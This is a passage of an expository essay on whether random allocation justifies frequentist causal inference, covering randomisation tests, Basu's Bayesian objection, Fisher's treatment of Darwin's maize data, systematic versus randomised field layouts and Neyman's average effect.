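# Can Random Allocation Justify Frequentist Inference About Causal Effects? The Argument and the Bayesian Objection

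## What random allocation is supposed to do

Random allocation means assigning patients, plots of land or other experimental units to treatments by a chance device, such as a coin, whose probabilities the experimenter knows. Berger, Bour and colleagues (2021), in *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials*, trace it to the English statistician Ronald Fisher and his book *The Design of Experiments*, and its use in medicine to A. Bradford Hill, who in 1946 designed a trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis.

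Experimenters allocate treatments at random because a plain comparison of two groups can mislead. Suppose that patients who took a drug recover sooner than patients who did not. The drug may have helped, but perhaps those who took it were younger or less ill to begin with, and then the same gap could have appeared with a useless drug. Age and initial illness are nuisance factors here, meaning factors other than the treatment that affect the outcome, whether or not anyone has recorded them. An experimenter can match the groups on the factors she has recorded, but not on those she has never thought of. If she assigns the drug by tossing a coin, the assignment does not depend on either kind of factor, so neither can systematically favour one group.

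Statisticians disagree about what random allocation contributes once the experiment is over. Frequentists use the known probabilities of the possible allocations to calculate how often an ineffective treatment would seem to work. Debabrata Basu, an Indian statistician who came to side with the Bayesians, objected that the allocation drawn carries no information about the treatment and that the allocations not drawn are irrelevant.

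### A trial with four units

Each unit in an experiment has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it. The difference between them is the treatment effect for that unit. Nobody observes this difference, because each unit either receives the treatment or doesn't, so one outcome is always missing.

A small data set from *Robust Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects via Randomization Distributions* (Huch, Feinberg and Dempsey, 2025) shows how frequentists get around the gap. Units 2 and 3 received the treatment and scored 4.9 and 3.4, while the untreated units, 1 and 4, scored 1.2 and 3.6. The treated units average 4.15 and the untreated 2.40, a difference of 1.75. Suppose high scores are good and the experimenter picked the two treated units at random, with each of the six possible pairs having a probability of 1/6.

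The sharp null hypothesis is that the treatment changes no unit's outcome. If it is true, unit 1 would also have scored 1.2 with the treatment, unit 2 would have scored 4.9 without it, and so on. Observation gives four of the eight potential outcomes and the hypothesis gives the other four, which is enough to calculate the difference that each of the six draws would have produced.

| Treated units | Mean of treated | Mean of untreated | Difference |
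|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 4.25 | 2.30 | 1.95 |
| 2 and 3 (the actual draw) | 4.15 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.50 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.05 | 3.50 | −0.45 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.40 | 4.15 | −1.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.30 | 4.25 | −1.95 |

The six differences, each with probability 1/6, form the randomisation distribution. They are also called the reference set, because the experimenter compares her result with them. Two of the six are at least as large as the observed 1.75. The significance level, or p-value, is the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, which here is 2/6, or about 0.33. (If large differences in either direction count as extreme, it is 4/6.) A treatment with no effect would produce a difference at least this large in one draw out of three, so the trial gives little reason to think the treatment worked. By convention, researchers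 look for a p-value of 0.05 or less. A trial with four units can't reach that level, since even the top row of the table has probability 1/6. With six units, three of them treated, there are 20 possible draws, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

The calculation does not require the scores to follow a bell curve, the units to resemble one another, or the analyst to list nuisance factors. Whatever made unit 1 score so low is already reflected in its score of 1.2, which stays the same in every row. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, describe this as separating nature's randomness, which lies in the potential outcomes, from the randomness the experimenter introduces through the draw. The test holds the potential outcomes fixed and relies on the draw, along with any further random step the analyst adds.

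The significance level depends on how the experimenter made the draw. Berger and colleagues specify that the reference set contains the allocations consistent with the procedure the trial used. If the experimenter had paired unit 1 with unit 2 and unit 3 with unit 4, then tossed a coin within each pair, the allocations in the two middle rows of the table would have been impossible. The units would have the same scores, but the significance level would be 2/4 instead of 2/6.

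Random allocation gives the frequentist a guarantee about a rule. Suppose that experimenters announce an effect whenever the significance level is 1/3 or less. If the treatment does nothing, the scores are the same whatever the draw, and only the top two rows of the table lead to an announcement. The rule therefore misleads in one third of draws. This is its error probability, the rate at which it would mislead over repeated use. In general, a rule that rejects the sharp null hypothesis at a significance level of α or less will reject it wrongly with a probability of at most α. *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* (2017) proves this for trials that allocate each unit by its own toss. The guarantee does not require a large number of units. According to *Inference with few treated units* (2025), it holds even when only one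 unit receives the treatment.

### Two uses of probability

An error probability of 5 per cent is different from a 5 per cent probability that this particular treatment is useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) illustrates the difference with an example. A student says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares five cups, tossing a coin to decide the order for each, and the student gets all five right. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing this, or about 3 per cent.

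For a frequentist, that 3 per cent is how often guessers would pass if a great many of them took the test. The experimenter cannot work out from it alone what share of those who pass can really taste the difference, because that also depends on how common the ability is. A frequentist also thinks it makes no sense to give the hypothesis "this student is guessing" a probability, since she either is guessing or is not.

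A Bayesian uses probability for degrees of belief, and hypotheses can have those. Bayes' rule says how belief in a hypothesis h should change on learning data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h) is the belief in the hypothesis before the data, P(h | d) the belief after them, and P(d | h) the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. In the encyclopedia's version, the experimenter starts with a belief of 1/3 that the student has the ability, which she takes to mean a 3/4 chance of being right on each cup. After five correct answers, her belief is 243/307, or 79 per cent. If she had started at 1 in 100, it would have risen only to about 7 per cent. So the Bayesian gets an answer about this student, but it depends on a starting belief about which people may reasonably differ.

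The two approaches also differ in whether they use results that did not occur. Bayes' rule uses only the observed data, whereas a significance level is a sum over possible results. In the four-unit trial, calculating it requires the five allocations that nobody drew.

### A coin that decides the number of trials

Frequentists have their own reasons for leaving out some of the results that might have occurred. Basu gives a simple example in *Ancillary Statistics, Pivotal Quantities and Confidence Statements*. An experimenter wants to know the probability θ that a trial succeeds. She flips a fair coin to decide whether to run 5 trials or 100. The flip results in 5 trials, and 3 succeed.

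The number of trials is part of her data, but it is an ancillary statistic, meaning that its distribution does not depend on the unknown parameter θ. The coin selects 5 trials half the time whether θ is 0.1 or 0.9. Learning that it selected 5 therefore gives her no information about θ. Under Bayes' rule, a factor that is the same for every value of θ cancels, so her beliefs about θ don't change. Whether the number of trials is ancillary depends on how it was determined. Basu alters the example so that a success on the first trial leads to 5 trials and a failure leads to 100. The number is then no longer ancillary, since a high θ makes 5 more likely.

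An ancillary statistic can still indicate how good the evidence is. Three successes in 5 trials and 60 in 100 both suggest that θ is about 0.6, but the larger sample gives a more reliable estimate. If θ is 1/2, the probability of 3 or more successes in 5 trials is 0.5, while the probability of 60 or more in 100 is about 0.028. A statistician who ignores the result of the coin toss that set the sample size would ask how often the whole procedure, including the toss, yields a success rate of 0.6 or higher. The answer is the average of the two probabilities, about 0.26, and he would have to report it for either result. This is correct as a long-run frequency, but it overstates the evidence against θ = 1/2 from 3 in 5 and greatly understates the evidence from 60 in 100.

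Basu writes that after observing 3 successes in 5 trials, it makes little sense to take comfort from excellent data that one might have obtained instead. The sensible reference set contains only the six possible results of 5 trials, from no successes to five. Fisher had given the same advice earlier. He wrote in 1935 that ancillary statistics give no information about the value of the parameter but "tell us how good an estimate we have made of it", and he compared their role to that of the sample size. He wanted statisticians to condition on them, which means holding them fixed at their observed values.

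Lehmann and Scholz, in *Ancillarity*, illustrate the appeal of conditioning on an ancillary with an example in which a coin toss determines which of two workers takes a measurement. Once we know who took it, the other worker's skill is irrelevant to how far we should trust the result. One need not be a Bayesian to accept this; Evans (2026), in his University of Toronto lectures *Theory of Statistical Inference*, teaches such conditioning as a necessary part of the frequentist approach.

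### The allocation as a coin

A random allocation looks very much like the coin in Basu's example. In the four-unit trial, the unknown parameters are the eight potential outcomes, and units 2 and 3 had a 1/6 probability of being the treated pair whatever those outcomes are. The allocation is therefore ancillary by definition. Yet the frequentist argument averages over all six allocations. If the experimenter followed Fisher's advice and held the allocation fixed, her reference set would shrink to one row of the table. Under the sharp null hypothesis, the difference would be certain to equal 1.75, so the significance level would be 1. It would be 1 for any other scores too, so the test could never reject the hypothesis.

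Lehmann and Scholz acknowledge that conditioning usually seems reasonable but here would largely defeat the purpose of randomising. Faced with this conflict, Basu gave up the randomisation test. Vovk (2024), in *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness*, finds conditioning very compelling when a coin has chosen between two measuring instruments, but counts its effect on randomised trials as a bad failure of the principle, because it would disable the most standard statistical tools in medicine. Both accept that the advice to condition conflicts with the advice to randomise, so logic alone does not settle which of them is right. They disagree about whether a draw among allocations resembles a draw between 5 and 100 trials in the way that makes conditioning sensible.

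### Designing an experiment and analysing it

This dispute is about whether to use the probabilities of the random draw when analysing an experiment. People often confuse it with a dispute about design, over whether experimenters should randomise at all. A person can say yes to one and no to the other.

Replying to his critics in 1980, Basu wrote that he had "no objection to prerandomization as such", and even thought that a scientist should have the draw witnessed and notarised to avoid being accused of doctoring the data. Berger and colleagues list benefits of randomization that don't depend on significance levels. A properly concealed random sequence makes it hard for a doctor to steer sicker patients towards one treatment, and chance tends to even out the groups, at least in large trials. They point out that a trial with a Bayesian analysis has these benefits too.

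Frequentists often randomise and then ignore the randomisation in their analysis. Berger and colleagues report that the most common approach is to apply a standard test as if the patients were a random sample from an infinite population. The choice of test can change the conclusion. Zhang and Zhao reanalysed part of an Australian trial in which six hospital wards lost their weekend allied health services, one ward a month, in a random order. They asked whether patients then stayed longer. A conventional linear model, which treats the variation between individual stays as normally distributed noise, gave a p-value of 0.0000 to four decimal places. A test based only on the 720 orders in which the wards could have lost the services gave 0.083. When Zhang and Zhao allowed for differences between the wards, the second p-value fell to 0.0042, so both analyses passed the usual 0.05 threshold.

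A frequentist has good reason to prefer the larger figures, because they rest on the fact that the hospital put the wards in a random order, whereas the linear model's account of the noise is an assumption. This does not answer Basu, who would ask why the 719 orders the hospital never used should matter once the trial is over.

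## Darwin's maize plants: Fisher's argument from the act of randomising

The test with five cups of tea is a variant of an experiment that Fisher carried out with a woman who claimed the same ability. *Another Look at the Lady Tasting Tea and Differences Between Permutation Tests* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2020) describes the original. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four with the milk first and four with the tea first, and serves them in random order. The woman knows that there are four of each and has to pick out the four with the milk first. There are 70 ways to pick four cups from eight, so if she can't taste the difference, her chance of picking the right four is 1/70, or about 1.4 per cent. Getting three right would be far less impressive, because 16 of the 70 selections contain exactly three of the right cups, so a woman with no ability would have a 17/70 chance, or about 24 per cent,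 of getting at least three right.

Hemerik and Goeman point out that her chance is 1/70 whatever her guessing habits, even if she tends to choose the first four cups or to alternate, because the experimenter gave each of the 70 orders the same probability. If he had instead made up an order that looked random to him, his habits might have matched hers. Two people who both think a random sequence should alternate would agree much more often than once in 70 trials.

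### Fifteen pairs of plants

Fisher applied the same reasoning to measurements, using heights that Charles Darwin had recorded. Darwin wanted to know whether maize plants from cross-fertilised seed grow taller than plants from self-fertilised seed. He compared them in 15 pairs, with one plant of each kind in a pair. By Fisher's account, the two plants in a pair had germinated at the same time and grew in the same pot. Fisher, in *The Design of Experiments*, subtracted the height of the self-fertilised plant from that of the crossed plant in each pair. In eighths of an inch, the differences are:

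49, −67, 8, 16, 6, 23, 28, 41, 14, 29, 56, 24, 75, 60, −48

The crossed plant was taller in 13 of the 15 pairs. The differences add up to 314 eighths of an inch, an average of 20.9 eighths, or about 2.6 inches. Growing conditions might explain this, since one spot in a pot can get more light or water than another, and the crossed plants may have happened to get the better spots.

Suppose that the kind of seed makes no difference to height, leaving aside for now any variation between individual seeds, and that someone had tossed a coin for each pair to decide which of the two spots the crossed plant got. In the first pair, the plant in one spot grew 49 eighths of an inch taller than the plant in the other. If the coin had landed the other way, the crossed plant would have been in the worse spot and the difference would have been −49. In every pair, the spots determine the size of the difference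 and the coin determines its sign. Fifteen tosses can produce 2^15 = 32,768 patterns of signs, all equally probable, and the total of the fifteen differences can be calculated for each pattern.

The significance level is the share of patterns with a total of 314 or more. With all 15 signs positive, the total would be 544. Changing a sign to minus lowers the total by twice the size of that difference, so a pattern reaches 314 only if the sizes of the differences with minus signs add up to 115 or less. In Darwin's data, these sizes are 67 and 48, which add up to exactly 115. Fisher's count, by number of minus signs, is as follows.

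| Minus signs | Patterns | Patterns with a total of 314 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 105 | 95 |
| 3 | 455 | 266 |
| 4 | 1,365 | 313 |
| 5 | 3,003 | 150 |
| 6 | 5,005 | 23 |
| 7 or more | 22,819 | 0 |
| All | 32,768 | 863 |

The level is 863/32,768, or 2.634 per cent. If large totals in either direction count as extreme, it doubles to 5.267 per cent. *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) gives the same percentages. Fisher found the arithmetic tedious, but a computer can now go through every pattern, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a short program for this.

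Fisher compared this with the standard method, the t-test. The t-test assumes that the differences come from a normal distribution, or bell curve, and its null hypothesis is that this distribution has a mean of zero. The analyst divides the average difference by its standard error, an estimate of how much the average would vary by chance, based on the scatter of the differences. For Darwin's plants this ratio is 20.933/9.746 = 2.148. If the null hypothesis were true, 15 differences would give a ratio above 2.145 or below −2.145 only 5 per cent of the time, so the result is just significant by the usual convention.

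The one-sided level is 2.485 per cent from the t-test and 2.634 per cent from the sign patterns. Part of the gap arises because 28 patterns give a total of exactly 314. The randomisation test counts them all as extreme, whereas a smooth curve in effect counts half of them. The two-sided levels, 4.97 and 5.27 per cent, fall on opposite sides of 5 per cent, but Fisher drew no conclusion from this. He thought the experiment was scarcely sufficient to stand alone on either test, but would carry considerable weight together with others that showed the same advantage.

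### What the missing coin changes

Darwin did not place the plants in each pair at random, which Fisher calls the experiment's one flaw. Fisher therefore concludes only that the same measurements from properly randomised pairs would have been on the verge of significance. If Darwin tended to put the crossed plants on the sunnier side of the pot, positive differences were more likely than negative ones even with identical seed, and the 32,768 patterns were not equally probable. An analyst may still assume that they were, but then the 2.634 per cent depends on a guess about how Darwin placed the plants. Zhang and Zhao call this a quasi-randomisation test, and reserve the term "randomisation test" for cases in which treatments were actually randomised.

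Some critics think this shows how little randomising adds. *Randomization does not help much, comparability does* (2018) points out that the same data put through the same test give the same number whether or not anyone randomised, so the only difference is in the account of what was done before the data were collected. But that account is either true or false, and if Darwin had tossed a coin to place his plants, the equal probabilities would have been a fact about how he placed them. Readers could then have accepted those probabilities without trusting his judgement about which spots were alike.

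Darwin's pairing is also open to question. In *Fisher's randomization test and Darwin's data*, Jacquez and Jacquez (2002) concluded from Darwin's description of the experiment that he had not made true paired comparisons. They consider Fisher's test sound but unsuited to Darwin's experiment. If the plants were not truly paired, there is no reason to reverse the signs of the differences within Darwin's pairs.

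Even with real pairs and a coin toss, the example would have a gap. The coin would decide where each plant grew, but being crossed or self-fertilised is a property of the seed. Some seeds are more vigorous than others of the same kind, wherever they are planted. If the first crossed plant owed part of its lead to a vigorous seed, moving it to the other spot would not have turned 49 into exactly −49. Fisher covers this by adding to his null hypothesis that both sets of seeds are random samples from identical populations. That is a claim about how the seeds were obtained, and randomising their positions doesn't make it true. The argument is more straightforward for a treatment that the experimenter can give to either unit of a pair, such as a fertiliser.

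### The argument in steps

For a treatment of that kind, Fisher's reasoning goes as follows.

1. If the sharp null hypothesis is true, every unit would have shown the outcome it did show under any allocation.
2. The experimenter drew the allocation in a way that gave every possible allocation the same probability, whatever the potential outcomes.
3. So if the sharp null hypothesis is true, the distribution of the chosen statistic is known, without any assumption about nuisance factors.
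4. In that distribution, a value at least as extreme as the observed one has a low probability.
5. The observed result is therefore evidence that the sharp null hypothesis is false.

*Randomization does not help much, comparability does* quotes the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's 1979 summary of the aim of randomising, which is to replace "uncertainty about the possible effects of nuisance factors" with "a probability statement about error". The experimenter doesn't know how much the light or the soil affected each plant. But because she assigned the treatment by tossing a coin, she knows that those effects were as likely to count against the treatment as in its favour, so she can calculate how often they would add up to a total as large as the one she found.

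Fisher uses an example to show that the amount of randomising matters. Suppose an experimenter tosses a single coin to decide whether all the crossed plants go on the west side of the pots or the east side. The toss favours neither kind of seed, and Fisher allows that one might call the experiment unbiased. But if a draught in the greenhouse dries out the east side, it shifts all 15 differences in the same direction. The t-test estimates the error from the scatter among the differences, and a shared shift adds nothing to that scatter, so the experimenter would mistake the draught's effect for an effect of the seed. With a separate toss for each pair, the draught would raise some differences and lower others, and the estimate of error would reflect this variation.

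The argument leaves the choice of statistic open, and the choice can matter a good deal. Fisher used the total of the differences, which gives a level of 2.63 per cent. An experimenter who instead counted the pairs in which the crossed plant was taller would have found 13 out of 15. Only 121 of the 32,768 patterns have two minus signs or fewer, so the level would be 0.37 per cent. The count is more favourable to the crossed plants because it ignores how much shorter they were in the other two pairs, by 67 and 48 eighths of an inch. Both levels are correct for their own statistic, but an experimenter who picked the more favourable one after seeing the results would lose the guarantee on error, so she has to choose beforehand.

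Basu objected to the last step of the argument, from a low probability before the draw to support for a conclusion after it. He did not dispute the arithmetic. According to Donald Rubin, who defended the test against Basu although he preferred Bayesian methods himself, a low significance level means that either the treatment has an effect, the draw did not have the probabilities we thought it had, or something unusual happened. Randomising properly is meant to exclude a faulty draw, which leaves an effect or an unusual event.

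As with the five cups, the significance level alone is not enough to choose between these two. Someone who has good grounds for thinking that nobody can taste the difference between the two kinds of tea may well prefer to believe in a piece of luck with a probability of 1/70.

A further difficulty is that the experimenter can see how the draw turned out. Suppose that one spot in each pair gets more sun. Before the tosses, the probability that the crossed plants will get the sunnier spot in 12 or more of the 15 pairs is 576/32,768, or about 1.8 per cent. The significance level already takes such draws into account, along with those that favour the self-fertilised plants. But after the tosses she can look at the pots. If the crossed plants do have the sunnier spot in 12 pairs, knowing that this seldom happens is little help, and a level that averages over all the draws seems the wrong guide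 to this one. If she sees no such imbalance, a frequentist would say that the average is the best guide available. This assumes that a known chance for a kind of trial should fix our belief about one particular trial, a step that philosophers call direct inference.

### From a test to an interval

A researcher usually wants to know not only whether there is an effect but how large it is. The sharp null hypothesis sets the effect to zero, but the same reasoning works for any hypothesis that specifies all the missing outcomes. Suppose that cross-fertilisation adds exactly τ eighths of an inch to the height of the plant in every spot. Subtracting τ from each of the 15 differences then leaves only what is due to the spots, and the coin again determines the signs. The experimenter can run the same test on the adjusted differences for every possible value of τ. The values that the test does not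 reject at 5 per cent form a 95 per cent confidence interval.

With τ = 41, for instance, the first difference becomes 8, the second becomes −108, and the total falls from 314 to −301. Of the 32,768 patterns, 834 have a total of −301 or lower. The table gives the results for this and three other values of τ.

| Added height τ, in eighths of an inch | Patterns at least as extreme, in one direction | Two-sided level |
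|---|---|---|
| −1/6 | 827 | 5.05% |
| 0 | 863 | 5.27% |
| 41 | 834 | 5.09% |
| 60 | 10 | 0.06% |

In eighths of an inch, any value below −1/6 or above 41 has a significance level under 5 per cent, so the interval runs from −1/6 to 41 (about −0.02 to 5.1 inches). The t-test gives a similar interval, from 0.03 to 41.8, but zero lies just inside the first interval and just outside the second. Since Darwin did not randomise, the first interval is hypothetical, as is the significance level it comes from.

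The interval leaves out the true value of τ only if the test rejects that value, which happens in at most 5 per cent of draws when the allocation is actually random. Like any error probability, this rate describes the procedure, not the particular interval obtained. Someone who doubts that a significance level measures evidence after the draw therefore has the same reason to doubt the interval.

The calculation also assumes that the effect is the same for every unit, which is a strong assumption about living things. Fisher's contemporary Jerzy Neyman preferred to ask about the average effect, which can be zero even if the treatment helps some units and harms others.

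### What Fisher claimed for the test

The chapter on Darwin's plants supports two views of the sign-pattern calculation. Fisher works through the t-test in detail but gives only the results of the sign-pattern calculation, which he offers as an independent check on the quicker methods in common use. This suggests that the calculation has a modest role. But he also writes that the physical act of randomising is "necessary for the validity of any test of significance", which would include the t-test.

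Fisher's later remarks have puzzled even his admirers. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference* (1956), he grants that random decisions are useful in games of strategy and that planned randomisation is essential for allocating experimental material, but says that it has "no useful part to play in the formation of opinion", and therefore none in significance tests meant to help form opinions. He may mean that nobody should use the probabilities of the random allocation to interpret an experiment, or he may mean only random steps that an analyst adds after the data are in, such as tossing a coin to settle a borderline result.

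Four years later, in the seventh edition of *The Design of Experiments*, Fisher added a short section on what were by then called non-parametric tests, which do not assume a normal distribution. He wrote that his 1935 example was the first of its class by many years, but that he "in no sense put forward" the method to replace the usual tests. He meant it to confirm their results when someone suspects, more often wrongly than rightly, that departures from normality have appreciably affected them. He also complained that non-parametric tests assume too much ignorance. In his view, experimenters usually know more about their material than textbook writers do, and pretending otherwise often leads to absurdities.

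Basu, who had heard Fisher lecture in India from the manuscript of the 1956 book, thought that Fisher had changed his mind. He found no mention of the randomisation test in that book, and he described the 1960 section as something like a disclaimer. He also cited a passage in which Fisher says that the populations to which a significance test refers have no objective reality and are products of the statistician's imagination. In another passage, from 1945, Fisher denies that a significance level must equal the frequency of rejection in repeated samples from a fixed population. Basu thought this came close to the Bayesian view that results which did not occur have no bearing on the evidence. He was more cautious about the sentence on the formation of opinion, and left open whether Fisher meant only random steps taken after the data were collected.

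David Hinkley, a statistician who commented on Basu's paper, doubted that Fisher had anything to retract. On his reading, Fisher never recommended the randomisation test for analysing data. He introduced it to show that randomising makes the usual normal-theory methods valid, and the close agreement between 2.485 and 2.634 per cent was meant to demonstrate this. Hinkley also saw no significance in Fisher's silence about randomisation in his 1956 book, since after 25 years his views were too well known to need repeating in a book on another subject.

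Oscar Kempthorne, a friend of Basu's who had based his own theory of experiments on randomisation, took neither side. He thought Fisher's writings were inconsistent and that the 1960 section was a polemic, written for reasons nobody knew. He added that the 1956 book still treats significance tests as one form of inference, and that there is no evidence that Fisher ever gave up the tea-tasting example.

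Hinkley's account fits the chapter best. Fisher presents the test as a check from the start, and the added section repeats this more sharply. He did not withdraw his larger claim either, since the later editions still contain the sentence about the validity of any test of significance, a few pages before the new section. Basu has a point about the passages from 1945 and 1956, which show Fisher moving away from the idea that a significance level is just a long-run frequency.

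But Hinkley's reading does not remove Basu's objection. If the t-test is valid because a coin decided the allocation, then we trust its 2.5 per cent because about that share of the possible allocations would have given a result as large as the observed one. The argument still depends on allocations that nobody drew, even if the experimenter never counts them.

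## Field plots: random layouts, balanced layouts and Neyman's average effect

Fisher formed his view that randomising makes the usual tests valid while working at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England that he joined in 1919. Trials there compared crop varieties or fertilisers on neighbouring plots, and the soil was the main nuisance factor. Soil fertility often rises or falls steadily across a field, a pattern agronomists call a fertility gradient.

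Fisher illustrated this with the yields of 20 adjacent strips of mangolds, a root crop, which had all received the same treatment. Piepho, Malik and Williams (2026) reprint the figures in *An empirical comparison of systematic and randomized field experimental designs*. The first five strips averaged 3,379 pounds and the last five 3,151. Suppose an experimenter had sown five equally good varieties in these strips, repeating the order ABCDE four times. Variety A, always first in its set, would have averaged 3,357 pounds, against 3,218 for E, and the whole difference would have come from the soil.

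In *Methods of Field Experimentation and the Statistical Analysis of the Results*, Wishart names the two simplest layouts that remove much of the soil's influence and still allow a valid estimate of error. In randomised blocks, the experimenter divides the field into blocks of neighbouring plots and puts every treatment into each block in random order. In a Latin square, each treatment appears once in every row and once in every column, and the experimenter picks the square at random from all that satisfy this rule.

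### What makes an estimate of error valid

In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) distinguished two aims that experimenters had confused. One was to make a trial precise, so that the measured difference between treatments is close to the true one. The other was to get a valid estimate of the remaining error, which the experimenter calculates from the variation among plots given the same treatment.

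Four plots in a row can show the distinction. Suppose they yield 4, 6, 8 and 10 whether or not they are treated, and the experimenter treats two of them. Any difference between the treated and untreated averages is then entirely error. She estimates the variance of this difference by halving the sample variance of each pair and adding the results.

| Treated plots | Difference | Squared error | Estimated variance |
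|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | −4 or 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | −2 or 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average over all six draws | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The last row shows what Fisher meant by validity. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, gives the general result that if the treatment does nothing and every allocation is equally probable, the real and the estimated error have the same average over the allocations. They can still differ in any single allocation. Here one rises as the other falls, because the total variation among the four plots is fixed, so a larger difference between the groups leaves less scatter within them.

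### Balanced layouts and Tedin's squares

An experimenter who knows that the field slopes may prefer a layout from the third row of the table, where the error is zero. W. S. Gosset, a brewer at Guinness who published as "Student" and devised the t-test, favoured this kind of balanced layout. His main example was the half-drill strip method. A farmer fills one half of a seed drill with variety A and the other half with B, then drives up the field and back again. The turn reverses the order, so the strips run ABBA, and a steady gradient helps both varieties equally.

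The table also shows the drawback of the balanced layouts, which have no error but would lead the experimenter to estimate a variance of 10. Olof Tedin, a Swedish geneticist, looked for this effect in real fields in 1931, working closely with Fisher. He used yields from uniformity trials, in which every plot gets the same treatment. He laid imaginary 5 × 5 Latin squares over these records, so he knew that the true difference between any two "varieties" was zero. He compared random squares with two systematic kinds.

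| Knut Vik square | Diagonal square |
|---|---|
| ABCDE | ABCDE |
| CDEAB | BCDEA |
| EABCD | CDEAB |
| BCDEA | DEABC |
| DEABC | EABCD |

In the Knut Vik square, the plots of each variety are a knight's move apart, which spreads the variety evenly across the field. In the diagonal square, each variety lies along diagonal lines, where a fertile streak could favour it. Yates reports in *A Fresh Look at the Basic Principles of the Design and Analysis* that Tedin found the Knut Vik squares more accurate than random ones, with estimates of error that were too high, and the diagonal squares less accurate, with estimates that were too low. Hinkley later cited these results in his reply to Basu.

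Yates shows that the Knut Vik square's gain must equal the diagonal square's loss. Fisher thought that the Knut Vik square had the larger bias because of a small arithmetical slip by Tedin. Once the analyst has removed the differences between rows and between columns, 16 independent comparisons among the 25 plots remain. Comparing the five varieties in a square uses four of them. Apart from relabelling, there are two Knut Vik and two diagonal squares, and each uses a separate set of four comparisons, so together they use all 16. Suppose that the squared variation in the 16 comparisons totals 160, an average of 10 each. If the Knut Vik squares average 8, the diagonal squares must average 12. The analyst estimates the error from the other 12 comparisons, which gives (160 − 32)/12 = 10.7 for a Knut Vik square and (160 − 48)/12 = 9.3 for a diagonal one.

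### "Student" against Fisher

"Student" argued in 1936 that randomising gives a valid estimate "usually at the expense of increasing the variability" compared with balanced layouts. He thought the half-drill method slightly overestimates its error, which would make its users cautious. Barbacki and Fisher (1936), in *A Test of the Supposed Precision of Systematic Arrangements*, called this a back-handed compliment, since an experimenter who overestimates the error will dismiss real differences as insignificant.

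They also disputed the gain in precision. They took the yields of a wheat field sown with a single variety, divided the field into 192 strips and labelled the strips in the repeating order ABBA, making 48 "sandwiches" of four. The A strips yielded 5,875 grams more than the B strips, an error of 1.745 per cent. The estimated standard error was only 0.659 per cent, so an experimenter would have announced a significant difference between two identical varieties. Tossing a coin for each sandwich to choose between ABBA and BAAB would have given a standard error of 0.699 per cent.

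An ABBA sandwich fails in this way when fertility changes along a curve. With yields of 1, 4, 9 and 16, the A strips total 17 and the B strips 13, and the error recurs each time the pattern is repeated. But Barbacki and Fisher compared a single error from a balanced layout with the typical error of random layouts. Forty-eight coin tosses could also have produced ABBA in every sandwich, and random layouts would give an error at least this large about once in 80 draws. Results from one field are not enough to show that balanced layouts are usually less precise.

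Their objection to the estimate of error is more convincing. An analyst could just as well have calculated it from neighbouring pairs of strips instead of sandwiches, which gives 0.897 per cent, and a systematic layout does not determine which figure is right. An experimenter who has randomised sandwiches must calculate the error from them.

"Student" died in 1937, and his last paper on the subject appeared soon afterwards. Neyman and Pearson (1938), in *Note on some points in student's paper*, explained parts of it that he had meant to revise. "Student" accepted that balanced layouts make small differences harder to detect, but argued that they make large ones easier to detect because the real error is smaller. The invented figures for the Knut Vik square illustrate this trade-off, if we treat the errors as normal and the estimate of error as constant. When two varieties differ by one standard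 error of a random square, the chance of a significant result is 17 per cent with a random square and 13 per cent with a Knut Vik square. When they differ by three standard errors, the chances are 85 and 86 per cent. A larger gain in precision would strengthen "Student's" argument.

Yates (1939), in *The comparative advantages of systematic and randomized arrangements*, replied that systematic layouts have several disadvantages. Nobody can be sure that the estimate of error from a systematic layout is unbiased, and analysts can defend several estimates. The layout compares some pairs of treatments more accurately than others, so a single figure for error does not suit every comparison. A pattern used in many trials can also repeat the same bias in all of them.

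Piepho and colleagues tested several of these points on a wheat uniformity trial with 500 plots. They assigned five imaginary treatments to plots within stretches of 20 and recorded how often a standard test at the 5 per cent level found a difference.

| Layout | False positives | Actual variance | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order in each block | 5.0% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| ABCDE EDCBA ABCDE EDCBA | 10.0% | 0.095 | 0.079 |
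| ABCDE four times | 1.7% | 0.065 | 0.089 |

The third layout behaved as "Student" expected: its error was smaller than that of the random blocks, and the estimate of that error was too high. The second layout, which looks better balanced, had a larger error and an estimate that was too low. The rates for these systematic layouts rest on only 120 overlapping stretches, with 12 false positives for the second layout and 2 for the third, but three other uniformity trials gave broadly similar results. In the second layout, the test wrongly found a difference between A and E in 16 per cent of stretches and between C and E in only 2 per cent, as Yates's point about pairs would suggest.

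Speed nevertheless has little doubt that "Student" was right in practice, and that the gain in precision outweighed the lack of validity. This may well be true of experimenters who knew their fields. Systematic strips are still useful when the aim is a map rather than a test. In simulations, *Optimal design for on-farm strip trials* found them better for mapping the best dose across a field when the response to the dose is curved. But a reader who has only the results of one balanced trial cannot tell whether its layout suited the soil, so she has to rely on the experimenter's judgement. A random layout would give her a known relation between the real and the estimated error, at least on average.

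### Neyman's average effect

So far we have assumed the sharp null hypothesis, under which the treatments have no effect on any plot. Neyman wanted to estimate an effect that might differ from plot to plot. *From urn models to box models* (Lin, Dudoit and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a paper he published in Polish in 1923. He described the allocation of varieties to plots as drawing balls from urns, which is mathematically the same as random allocation, though he did not propose randomising.

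Each plot i has two potential outcomes, Yi(1) with the treatment and Yi(0) without it, and τi is the difference between them. The average effect τ is the mean of τi over all N plots. The experimenter treats n1 plots chosen at random, leaves the other n0 untreated, and estimates τ by the difference between the two group means.

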